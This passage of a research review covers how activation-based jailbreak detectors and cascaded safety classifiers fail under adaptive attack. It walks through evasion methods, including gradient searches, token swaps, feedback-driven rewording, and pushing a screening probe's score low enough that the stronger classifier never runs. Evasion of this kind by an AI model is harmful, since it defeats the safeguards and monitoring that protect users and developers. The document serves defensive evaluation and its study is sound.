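| HiddenDetect | Llama2-7B | Text | 5% | – | About 4% detected |
| HiddenDetect | Vicuna-7B | Text | 5% | – | About 0% detected |
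| MTK | Vicuna-7B | Text | 5% | 95% detected (on Llama2-7B) | 85% detected |
| JBShield | Llama-3-8B | Text | – | 0% of attacks succeeded | 46% of attacks succeeded |
| RTV | Llama-3-8B | Text | – | AUROC 0.99 | At most 7% of attacks succeeded |
| State-space detector | Mamba-130M | Embeddings, within a small limit | 56% on harder harmless prompts | 100% detected | 100% detected |
| State-space detector, plain requests | Mamba-130M | Text | 56% on harder harmless prompts | 100% detected | 0% detected |
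| State-space detector, requests inside a template | Mamba-130M | Text | 56% on harder harmless prompts | 100% detected | 100% detected |

Dashes mark missing figures. The models are small, with at most 8 billion weights. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't use any of these detectors.

HiddenDetect compares activations from several selected layers, taken at the prompt's last token, with a direction associated with refusals. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, then tested it on 500 harmless prompts and 500 attacks adapted to it. The attacks succeeded 81% of the time against Llama2-7B and 90% against Vicuna-7B, and HiddenDetect caught almost none of them.

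To combine the two results, Zhang and colleagues use

evasion rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

This formula is correct only if the detector is equally likely to catch successful and unsuccessful attacks. In the earlier example of 100 altered requests, 40 drew harmful replies and 60 raised no alarm. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, but the true figure was 15%. The error hardly matters for HiddenDetect, because that detector caught almost nothing, but it could matter for one that catches most attacks.

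At each layer, MTK ranks a fixed collection of reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the rank of the closest harmless one. A harmless prompt might have a harmless nearest neighbour at every layer, giving the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, while a jailbreak might start among harmful prompts and move closer to harmless ones, giving 9, 6, 2, 1. A second program, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks.

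MTK's 85% is the highest detection rate in the table for text attacks that must also get past a model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe the design as hard to optimise against, which is an advantage but also a reason to treat the result with caution. Ranks change in whole steps, such as from 2 to 1, so gradients give a tester little guidance. The attack may have failed partly because the search was weak, a problem Carlini and colleagues call gradient masking.

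JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores highly on two measures, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but the detector misses any attack that scores low on either one. The JBShield paper had reported that no attacks of one kind succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. When Derya and Sunar adapted that kind of attack to the detector, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. JBShield can also steer the model back towards refusing. With this switched on, up to 30.7% of attacks succeeded.

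Their own detector, RTV, measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual the combination is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for a reference group of prompts, and Σ records how the numbers vary together in that group. If there were only two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them were 0.9, a prompt with the values (1, 1) would have a distance of about 1, while one with the values (1, −1) would have a distance of about 4.5. The second distance is larger because the two numbers normally rise and fall together, even though neither value is unusual alone.

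The attacks that defeated JBShield produced inconsistent patterns of this kind across layers, and RTV separated them from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of it. At most 7% of these attacks succeeded, and they took 13 times as much computation. This is a good result, but the same team designed both the detector and the attack. The extra computation would also deter few people if they could reuse a successful prompt.

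### A score that barely moved

Thapliyal's detector scores each prompt and flags those above 0. In one test, a gradient-based search altered the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts to lower their scores. The mean score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still flagged all 20.

The result supports very little because the permitted change was tiny. Its length over the whole prompt could not exceed 0.5. Mamba-130M, the language model that supplies the embeddings, uses 768 numbers per token, so a 20-token prompt has 15,360 numbers. Spreading a change of length 0.5 equally across them moves each one by about 0.004.

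Thapliyal says the attack failed because the margin, about 3.7, far exceeds the limit of 0.5. But 3.7 is a score and 0.5 is a distance between embeddings, so we can't compare them directly. Finding where the detector fails would have required testing larger and larger limits.

The detector did fail in another test in the same paper, missing all 30 plain harmful requests when a white-box tester could replace tokens. A tester who could see the detector's score but not its gradients got 93.3% of them past it. The test measured detector scores, not whether the replies were harmful and usable, so some of the altered requests may no longer have served their original purpose.

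Neither attack worked on requests wrapped in a longer template. The detector averages over all the tokens, so a few replacements have little effect in a long prompt. The attacks might have done better if the tester had been allowed more replacements.

Using a threshold of 0 also makes the detector look harder to evade than it would be at a more practical setting. At 0, it flagged 55.7% of the harder harmless prompts, such as ordinary questions about security or medicine. Raising the threshold to 2.46 reduced the false positive rate to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of harmful prompts. But a prompt that scores 3.681 is only about 1.2 above the new threshold, a third of its former distance, so an attack would not have to lower the score nearly as far.

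Thapliyal mainly aimed to prove a limit on how much an attacker can disturb the running summary. Suppose the summary is a single number that keeps 90% of its value from one token to the next, and an attacker can add at most 1 unit of disturbance per token. The total disturbance then cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If the summary grew by 9% per token, the disturbance could grow without limit. Training a small classifier of toxic comments to keep this per-token growth factor below 1 raised the share of comments with a guaranteed verdict from 41% to 59%.

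That guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0001 in each number, which is less than a typical typing error causes. It applies only to the toxic-comment classifier, not the jailbreak detector. Because the jailbreak detector reads embeddings from before the model's first layer, its results are weak evidence about detectors that read activations from deeper layers.

### Training the detector on attacked examples

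The obvious repair is to collect inputs that got past the detector, label them as harmful and train the detector on them. This changes only the detector's weights, so the language model answers as well as before, but the detector raises more false alarms or misses more attacks.

For a linear probe, the margin explains this drawback. In the earlier example, a change of length 1.5 could lower a harmful prompt's score by 3, bringing it down to the threshold. A change of the same length in the opposite direction can raise a harmless prompt's score from 2 below the threshold to 1 above it. Training on these worst cases pushes the probe to leave a gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts.

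Sometimes no such gap exists. If a harmful activation and a harmless one are less than 3 apart, changes of up to 1.5 to each can turn both into the same activation. No detector that reads only this activation, however complex, can then classify both correctly in the worst case, so the developer has to accept either a miss or a false alarm. This could be a serious problem in cybersecurity, where attacks and legitimate defensive work look alike.

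There is little evidence on what happens when an attacker adapts to the retrained detector. Thapliyal proposes this kind of training as future work. The closest evidence comes from JBShield, whose setup already uses examples of jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar's attack kept working when they varied the number of examples from 10 to 50. The examples were of known jailbreaks, not the new attack, so this result doesn't show that retraining on the new attack would fail.

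MTK and RTV, which did better under attack, need no jailbreak examples. They learn what more ordinary prompts look like and flag departures from that. Two detectors are too few to establish that this approach is better, especially as both also read many layers, which could explain their results. But the approach avoids a weakness of retraining, where the attacker can look for something the new examples don't cover. Training on random typing errors worked fairly well for David and colleagues, but such errors are easier to handle because nobody chooses new ones in response.

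### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, which researchers were applying to language models by 2024, changes the language model instead of the detector. During training, one process alters the model's activations to make it misbehave, and another adjusts the weights so that it behaves well anyway. Researchers hope that a model that withstands many internal changes will also withstand prompts nobody has thought of.

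This training can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them worse. Developers therefore mix in ordinary prompts and penalise changes in the model's replies to them. Preserving normal behaviour gets harder as the model has to withstand larger internal changes.

Mishra and colleagues later tested a Llama model that had this kind of training, and steering still got past its refusals on most prompts. Circuit Breakers, a related method from 2024, trains a model to divert harmful activations before they produce a reply. Derya and Sunar report that other researchers later got past both released models every time by attacking the input embeddings.

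In *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, Mosafer (2026) compared monitors of increasing strength on three small models. A learned monitor held up best on re-test, but only because attacks on it mostly stopped working, not because it raised alarms. A training-time defence failed its re-test.

Even if a repair of this kind succeeds, whoever runs the detector may need to give a frozen probe a new threshold or retrain it completely, as they may after any other model update.

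### Activation consistency training

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, also train the language model. They start with pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. The original model refuses the plain request, so they train the new model to have the same activations on the disguised version:

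loss = Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_old(plain)‖²

The sum runs over every layer and over the tokens that end both prompts, usually about six. These formatting tokens mark where the user's message stops and the model's reply begins. By then, the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started to answer. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The original model produces (2, 1) for the plain request, and the new model produces (0, 1) for the disguised one. The loss at that token and layer is (0 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 4, and it falls to zero as the new model learns to treat the two requests alike. A similar term for harmless prompts discourages other changes.

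To defend against jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues trained each of five open-weight models on about 100 such pairs and 100 ordinary instructions. They trained separate versions to resist prompt injection, where the disguised prompt is an ordinary task with a hostile instruction hidden in its data. They then trained a new attacker from scratch against each repaired model. The attacker was another language model, which learned from the target's replies and a score for each attempt.

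The table shows how far MMLU scores, a broad measure of knowledge, fell for the versions trained against jailbreaks. The other columns show how often the newly trained attackers succeeded.

| Model | MMLU, original → repaired | Jailbreaks, original → repaired | Prompt injections, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.1% → 75.2% | 94% → 1% | 100% → 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.3% → 75.0% | 100% → 0% | 96% → 59% |
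| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% → 57.4% | 100% → 14% | 100% → 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69.6% → 66.9% | 88% → 33% | 100% → 96% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9% → 70.1% | 97% → 0% | 91% → 50% |

The jailbreak results are strong, because an attack counted as successful if any of 40 attempts at a request worked. However, the repair lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. The main alternative in the study, training the model to copy its original replies, lowered scores less on every model but withstood the new attackers less well on four of the five.

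The repair worked much less well against prompt injection. Gemma shows how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be: after the repair, such attacks succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on average in any of three benchmarks, but a newly trained attacker succeeded on 96% of test cases. (It had eight attempts at each, which accounts for some of the gap.)

None of these attackers had white-box access. Shah and colleagues say that attacks with direct access to gradients may still succeed. Their analysis gives a reason to expect this, since they could undo most of the repair on Qwen3-8B by editing the activations.

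The method might help a detector that reads the same formatting tokens, because a disguised request would produce activations like those of a plain one. But the study measured only whether the models refused and did not test a detector.

### How a weakened probe distorts an evaluation

Some evaluators want to use probes to estimate how often something harmful happens, as well as to stop individual conversations. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the case for doing so. If a model behaves badly in one of every 10,000 test cases, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. The behaviour may still be common in real use, where the circumstances that trigger it may arise more often. A probe that recognises those circumstances from the model's internals could estimate how common they are in real traffic.

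The estimate has to allow for the probe's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the probe flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Srivastava defines the quality of a probe as

quality = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect probe has a quality of 1. A probe that flags cases at random has a quality of 0, however many it flags.

If the true share of misuse is p, the probe flags this share of all cases:

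flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the corrected estimate:

p = (flagged − (1 − specificity)) / quality

Suppose the specificity is 0.99, the sensitivity is 0.90 and 1% of cases are misuse. The probe flags 0.9% of all cases correctly and 0.99% wrongly, or 1.89% in total. Its quality is 0.89, and the corrected estimate is (1.89% − 1%) / 0.89 = 1%, which matches the true rate.

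If attackers learn to evade the probe and its sensitivity falls to 0.30, it flags 0.3% + 0.99% = 1.29% of cases. An evaluator who doesn't know about the attack still divides by 0.89 and estimates misuse at (1.29% − 1%) / 0.89, or about 0.33%. The estimate has fallen by two thirds, although misuse is as common as before.

| Actual sensitivity | Share flagged | Estimate that assumes 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
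| 0.90 | 1.89% | 1.00% |
| 0.60 | 1.59% | 0.66% |
| 0.30 | 1.29% | 0.33% |
| 0 | 0.99% | −0.01% |

HiddenDetect's result was close to the last row, and it caught almost none of the adapted attacks. An evaluator relying on such a probe would conclude that misuse had disappeared.

Collecting more data doesn't help. With a million cases, the usual 95% confidence interval around the wrong estimate runs from about 0.30% to 0.35%, so the evaluator would be confident in a figure that is a third of the true one. Srivastava also derives a number of samples that is enough to estimate the overall risk to within e, with a probability of error of at most η:

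samples = 18 / (quality² × e²) × ln(12 / η)

The formula gives about 1.2 million samples at a quality of 0.89, and 11.7 million at 0.29, for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence. But it assumes that the evaluator knows both error rates and that they stay fixed, and an adaptive attack breaks that assumption.

An unnoticed change in specificity distorts the estimate too. If the sensitivity stays at 0.90 but a model update lowers the specificity from 0.99 to 0.98, the estimate rises from 1% to 2.1%. This error is easier to fix, because the evaluator can remeasure the false positive rate on stored harmless prompts. Measuring sensitivity under attack requires harmful prompts adapted to the probe, and a new attack can make the result outdated.

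Reporting a range is safer. If white-box tests suggest that attackers could push the sensitivity as low as 0.30, a flagged share of 1.29% is consistent with a misuse rate anywhere from 0.33% to 1%, a wide range that includes the true rate.

### Inherited weaknesses or unfair tests?

Researchers disagree about what these failures show. Some argue that detectors share the weaknesses of the networks they monitor, because a prompt that distorts a model's activations enough to get past its refusals also distorts the detector's input, and that detectors add weaknesses of their own. Others argue that the tests overstate the danger because they allow changes that no user could make.

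Changes to text alone defeated HiddenDetect and JBShield, which is good evidence of inherited weaknesses. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, found that a tester may not need white-box access. They studied a probe on Llama-3.3-70B that recognises high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm or large benefits. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets.

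Blandfort and Graham asked GPT-5 to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss, and told it after each batch which ones had worked and briefly why. The probe missed 8.0% of the first batch but 63.6% in the second half of the run. Feedback also helped two of the three weaker models, but the miss rate for gpt-oss-120b stayed at around 4%. Another language model decided which conversations were really high-stakes, and Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its decisions. "High-stakes" is also a vaguer category than misuse, which may make borderline misses easier to find.

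There is also evidence that detectors can work even when refusals fail. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that activations associated with harm can persist when a jailbreak succeeds, which fits the basic assumption behind probes. HiddenDetect's failure is compatible with this finding, because it shows only that an attack can remove one sign of harm at one token and still get an answer. Other signs may remain elsewhere in the activations.

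If so, a detector should check more places, as MTK and RTV do. Derya and Sunar warn that this isn't enough, because earlier attacks defeated detectors that used the same distance measure on thousands of raw activation values. They hope RTV will hold up because the attacker's two goals conflict. A prompt has to stop the model from refusing while still looking like an ordinary prompt at several layers, and RTV measures the same direction that controls refusals. The attack's 7% success rate supports this idea, but a different attack might avoid the conflict.

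The argument that the tests are unfair is that they give attackers too much access. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that the most realistic threat to deployed autonomous systems is an outsider with no access to the model's internals, and calls the detection signal "structurally inaccessible to the adversary". An outsider can't read the signal but can still change it by choosing different words. Blandfort and Graham's results suggest that someone can learn which words evade the probe from its verdicts alone. Thapliyal's tester learned this from the detector's scores.

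However, both testers got more feedback than an ordinary user does. A user sees a reply or a refusal, and often doesn't know which safeguard caused the refusal. So we can't infer from these two studies how quickly a user could learn the same thing.

The objection is strongest against tests that edit embeddings or activations, such as those on Circuit Breakers and Mishra and colleagues' tests on a Llama model. It is much weaker against the tests of HiddenDetect and JBShield, because although the tester needed white-box access to find the attack text, anyone could then send it to the same system.

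The question for a commercial model is whether adversarial text found on one system also works on another. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which adversarial text developed on open models also worked on models whose internals the testers couldn't see, but Shah and colleagues report that their trained attackers didn't seem to transfer easily to frontier models. Neither case required the text to get past a hidden activation-based detector as well, a requirement that should make transfer harder.

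The evidence favours the view that detectors that look for a single sign of harm inherit weaknesses. It is still too thin to decide whether the same is true of detectors that read many layers, because the encouraging results come from their designers. A better test would have an independent team attack MTK or RTV twice, once with white-box access and once with only the replies and refusals that a user sees. If the detector failed only the white-box test, the objection that such tests are unfair would be much more convincing.

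## What the findings mean for a deployed service

White-box tests have shown that a tester who can read a model's activations and gradients can often find text that a detector misses. An attacker using a hosted service cannot read the activations or gradients, because a company runs the model and users only send text. The attacker also has to get past the model's refusals and any other safeguards, and still get an answer good enough to use.

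### From a missed alarm to harm

Attackers on a hosted service learn little from each attempt because they don't see the detector's scores. They can make up for this by trying often, so it matters how the company responds to repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past every safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

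1 − 0.999^k

This is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. A company that logs attempts and closes suspicious accounts can keep the number of attempts, k, small. The formula somewhat understates the company's risk, because real attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts.

Anthropic's red-teaming figures suggest that a sustained attack is easy to notice. The company invited outsiders to attack its production system. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, over 100 times the rate for ordinary traffic, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. These participants made about 198,000 attempts, so the system must have refused at least 9,900. If a service closed accounts after 100 refusals, one person making all these attempts would have lost at least 99 accounts.

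Logs help less against someone who prepares an attack elsewhere. If text developed on another model also worked on the service, the attacker might need only a few attempts, although it is uncertain how often such text gets past a hidden detector. Others can also copy a published jailbreak in minutes, even if it took weeks to find.

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks of the kinds that had got past an older Anthropic system. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find jailbreaks that weaken the answers less. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models' safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites newer research in which the loss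 disappears as models become more capable.

### Anthropic's production system

How much a probe's failure matters depends on which other safeguards must also fail. In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text-reading classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In the shadow deployment, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe had sent to the classifier.

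Combining scores helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each gives harmful exchanges a score of 2 on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, each detector alone misses about 2.3% of harmful exchanges. If the system averages the two scores, the standard deviation of the error becomes

√((1 + r) / 2)

where r is the correlation between the two detectors' errors.

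| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of the average | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.2% |

If harmless exchanges score −2 on average with the same spread of errors, the false positive rate falls in the same way. Adding a second detector that makes nearly the same mistakes as the first therefore raises running costs but hardly improves accuracy.

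Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in their recorded red-team exchanges. The probe's scores correlated less with those of the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 than two text-reading classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text-reading classifiers, even though that pair uses more compute. All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs.

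The weights for each pair were chosen using the same exchanges on which the results were reported, but equal weights did almost as well. A more serious limitation is that the exchanges came from attacks on other safeguards. Someone attacking this system would keep looking for prompts that both detectors miss, so the detectors' errors could be more closely correlated than they were in these exchanges.

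### Red-teaming four systems

Anthropic has tested four versions of its safeguards in similar bounty programmes. Participants tried to find one prompting strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The maximum reward was $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the programme. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

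The oldest system has one classifier for the prompt and another that reads the reply by itself. The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. In the two-stage system, a small text-reading classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The production system uses the probe for screening.

| System | Computing overhead, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
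|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest system | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities and by far the lowest cost, though it flagged slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system.

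A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If the production system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but the chance of finding no more than one would still be about 12%. If it were only as good as the exchange classifier, that chance would be 48%. The results are therefore modest evidence that the production system is more robust than the oldest one, and almost no evidence that it is more robust than the other two. There is firmer evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced the cost without a visible loss of robustness.

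No participant found an attack on the production system that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants had found four such attacks on the oldest system, but if attacks succeeded at the same rate on the production system, 198,000 attempts would still produce none about a third of the time.

The systems also protected different Claude models. For the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, showed participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes should have made the red-teamers more effective, so the table may understate how much the safeguards improved.

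Participants in the bounty programme also missed attacks that others could find. As mentioned earlier, outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. The production system's results include no such jailbreak, but experts might still be able to find one.

### What black-box tests reveal about white-box weaknesses

A successful black-box attack is strong evidence of a real problem, because the attacker had the same access as an ordinary user and every safeguard failed. It also shows the developer roughly how many hours an attack takes, which a white-box margin does not.

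A failed attack reveals much less about the probe. Anthropic's counts are for whole systems, so they could look the same whether the probe was strong or the classifier made up for a weak one. The difference would matter if attackers learned to keep the probe's score low.

The developer can learn more by rerunning the recorded attempts and checking the probe's score on each. Suppose two systems each refuse 1,000 harmful exchanges. In one, the probe scores every exchange far above the threshold at which it passes them on, while in the other, 200 exchanges score only just above it. The black-box results are identical, but the second system is much closer to failing.

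Even these scores cover only prompts that people happened to try without seeing the probe's output. Finding the worst cases still requires a search that uses the model's internals.

Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during development. A white-box test of the detector alone would miss such bugs because they are in the software around it, so developers also need to test the complete service.

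### Cascades and the traffic that nobody checks

The main reason to use a cascade is its cost, which Anthropic's 2025 study expresses as

cost = c_1 + f × c_2

where c_1 is the cost of screening an exchange, c_2 is the cost of the closer check, and f is the share of traffic that gets one.

The formula explains most of the saving in Anthropic's production system. The figures here treat the Haiku classifier's compute as 1. In the two-stage system, the small classifier used about a third as much and passed on 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055. This is roughly one-eighth of the earlier total, in line with the overheads in the table.

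Google's cascade compares the probe's score for each prompt with two thresholds. It treats the prompt as harmless if the score is at or below the lower threshold, and as harmful if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model classifies only the prompts that score in between, and its classification replaces the probe's. With thresholds of −1 and 3, for example, the system would clear a prompt that scores −2, flag one that scores 4, and send one that scores 1 to the language model.

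Kramár and colleagues calculated the cost and weighted error for many pairs of thresholds. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade with a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The two results seem to come from different settings, because passing on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything.

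The error bars overlap for most settings, so it is uncertain whether the cascade is more accurate than Flash, but the saving is much clearer. Beyond a certain point, passing more prompts to the language model raised the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable on the clearest cases.

In Google's design, a prompt that the probe scores as clearly harmful gets no second check, so a false positive stands. In Anthropic's design, a classifier checks every exchange the probe flags and can correct a false positive. Neither design checks anything the probe scores as harmless.

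Cunningham and colleagues (2025) warn that using a low-compute detector to decide which prompts reach a stronger one could allow new attacks. If an attacker can get the first detector to classify a harmful prompt as clearly harmless, the prompt never reaches the stronger one. Even a small weakness in the first detector on ordinary data could then give the attacker a large advantage.

This could happen with Anthropic's combined score. Suppose the probe sends exchanges that score above −1 to the classifier, and the system refuses those with a combined score above 0. A harmful exchange gets +2 from the probe and +3 from the classifier, for a combined score of 2.45, so the system refuses it. An attacker then rewords the request until the probe's score falls to −1.5, while the classifier would still give +3. The combined score would be 0.53, enough for a refusal, but the system never calculates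 it because the probe doesn't send the exchange to the classifier.

Ordinary tests can hide this problem. In the 2025 study, some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the low-compute detector cleared harmless prompts that the stronger one would have flagged. This helps on a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can try to write harmful prompts that the low-compute detector also clears.

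A white-box test of a cascade should therefore measure how far harmful cases are from both the threshold for passing them on and the threshold for refusing them. The developer can lower the first threshold to increase the distance from it, but passing on more traffic adds overhead. If Anthropic's probe passed on 11% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the overhead would roughly double.

A company could also send the classifier a random sample of the exchanges that the probe clears. With a 1% sample, someone who got 100 harmful exchanges past the probe would have a 63% chance of having at least one checked. This could help the company discover an ongoing attack, but it would rarely stop any given harmful exchange.

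Attackers without internal access are also a danger. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated attack without such access got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest combining the techniques with measures aimed at users.

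### The AI Security Leaderboard's advice

The AI Security Leaderboard recommends several layers of safeguards, so that one can stop an attack that gets past another. Timm and colleagues describe activation monitors as a potentially important layer that can detect a harmful reply before the model has written anything usable. They say these monitors can often be harder to bypass than text-only filters because they are tied to the model's own understanding of its reply. They add that developers have to calibrate and validate the monitors.

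This advice is based on experience and published defences, not on a test of activation monitors. The leaderboard tests whole services. Its July 2026 tests covered 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, expert combinations |
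|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is consistent with the advice because the model has activation classifiers, but the test can't show how much they contributed. Google also uses probes in some public versions of Gemini, but it is unclear whether they protected the version that failed.

The leaderboard left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses or use its internals. A score of zero is therefore good evidence of resistance to common jailbreaks, but not to white-box attacks. The failures of HiddenDetect and JBShield show that a monitor can read the model's activations and still be easy to evade.

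### Open-weight models

Timm and colleagues warn that people who can't misuse one model may try others. They could also run an open-weight model themselves without the detector.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can attach a probe to its own copy to monitor its customers, but the probe can't monitor copies that other people run. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its creator built it on an open-weight model and claimed to have fine-tuned it on material about malware.

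White-box results are more relevant to a company hosting an open-weight model than to one hosting a closed model. Attackers can download the same model and compute its activations and gradients, so only the detector's weights and threshold remain secret. They still have to send text to the company's service, but they can do much more of the preparation on their own copy of the model.

A detector on a closed model is most valuable where that model can do something that open-weight models can't. If a downloadable model can help equally well with a particular attack, blocking the request on a commercial service does little to stop a determined person.

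Theft of a closed model's weights would remove this protection, which is one of the main risks of giving outsiders white-box access for testing.

### Should outside evaluators get white-box access?

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which covers only closed models. The researchers don't define how much access is enough, but they set out the benefits and risks of different levels.

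The terms are still unsettled. The report's definition of grey-box access includes token probabilities, some internal activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. OpenAI used the same term for a different set of information, which it gave the UK AI Security Institute. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving external evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate, but Hurel and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what this means in practice.

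Developers work quickly and under commercial pressure, so they may overlook problems that an independent evaluator would find. But an evaluator with black-box access can try only a limited number of inputs, and the choice of inputs can bias the result. Without knowing how the system works, the evaluator may also misidentify the cause of a failure. Hurel and colleagues conclude that white-box access probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk.

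This argument is especially strong for activation-based detectors, because outsiders can't measure a probe's margin by sending prompts. Without internal access, they have to rely on the company's own account.

The case against granting access is mainly about security. The report rates how much each kind of access could contribute to different threats, where "high" means that the access is a primary means of carrying out the threat.

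| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high. This matters particularly for detectors, because a detailed report on a detector's weaknesses would help an attacker even if the model's weights stayed secret.

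A leak of model weights can be impossible to reverse. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. If a closed model's weights leaked, the company could improve the detector on its own service but couldn't add one to the leaked copies.

Hurel and colleagues favour matching the protection to each evaluation over a blanket ban. They recommend secure environments that prevent evaluators from exporting the weights, along with logged sessions, vetted staff and credentials that expire automatically. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report dangerous findings to the developer within a fixed time.

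Some detector tests could work with much less than full white-box access. For a linear probe that reads one activation, calculating the margin requires only the score, the threshold and the norm of the probe's weight vector. An evaluator could send test prompts to a secure environment run by the company and receive the margins without seeing the model's weights.

Testing nonlinear probes and searching for text that evades a detector usually also require gradients. The company could compute these inside the same environment, although each result would reveal more about the model and the detector. The evaluator would also need evidence that the environment uses the same versions of the model and detector as customers do, because an update can change both the activations and the margins.
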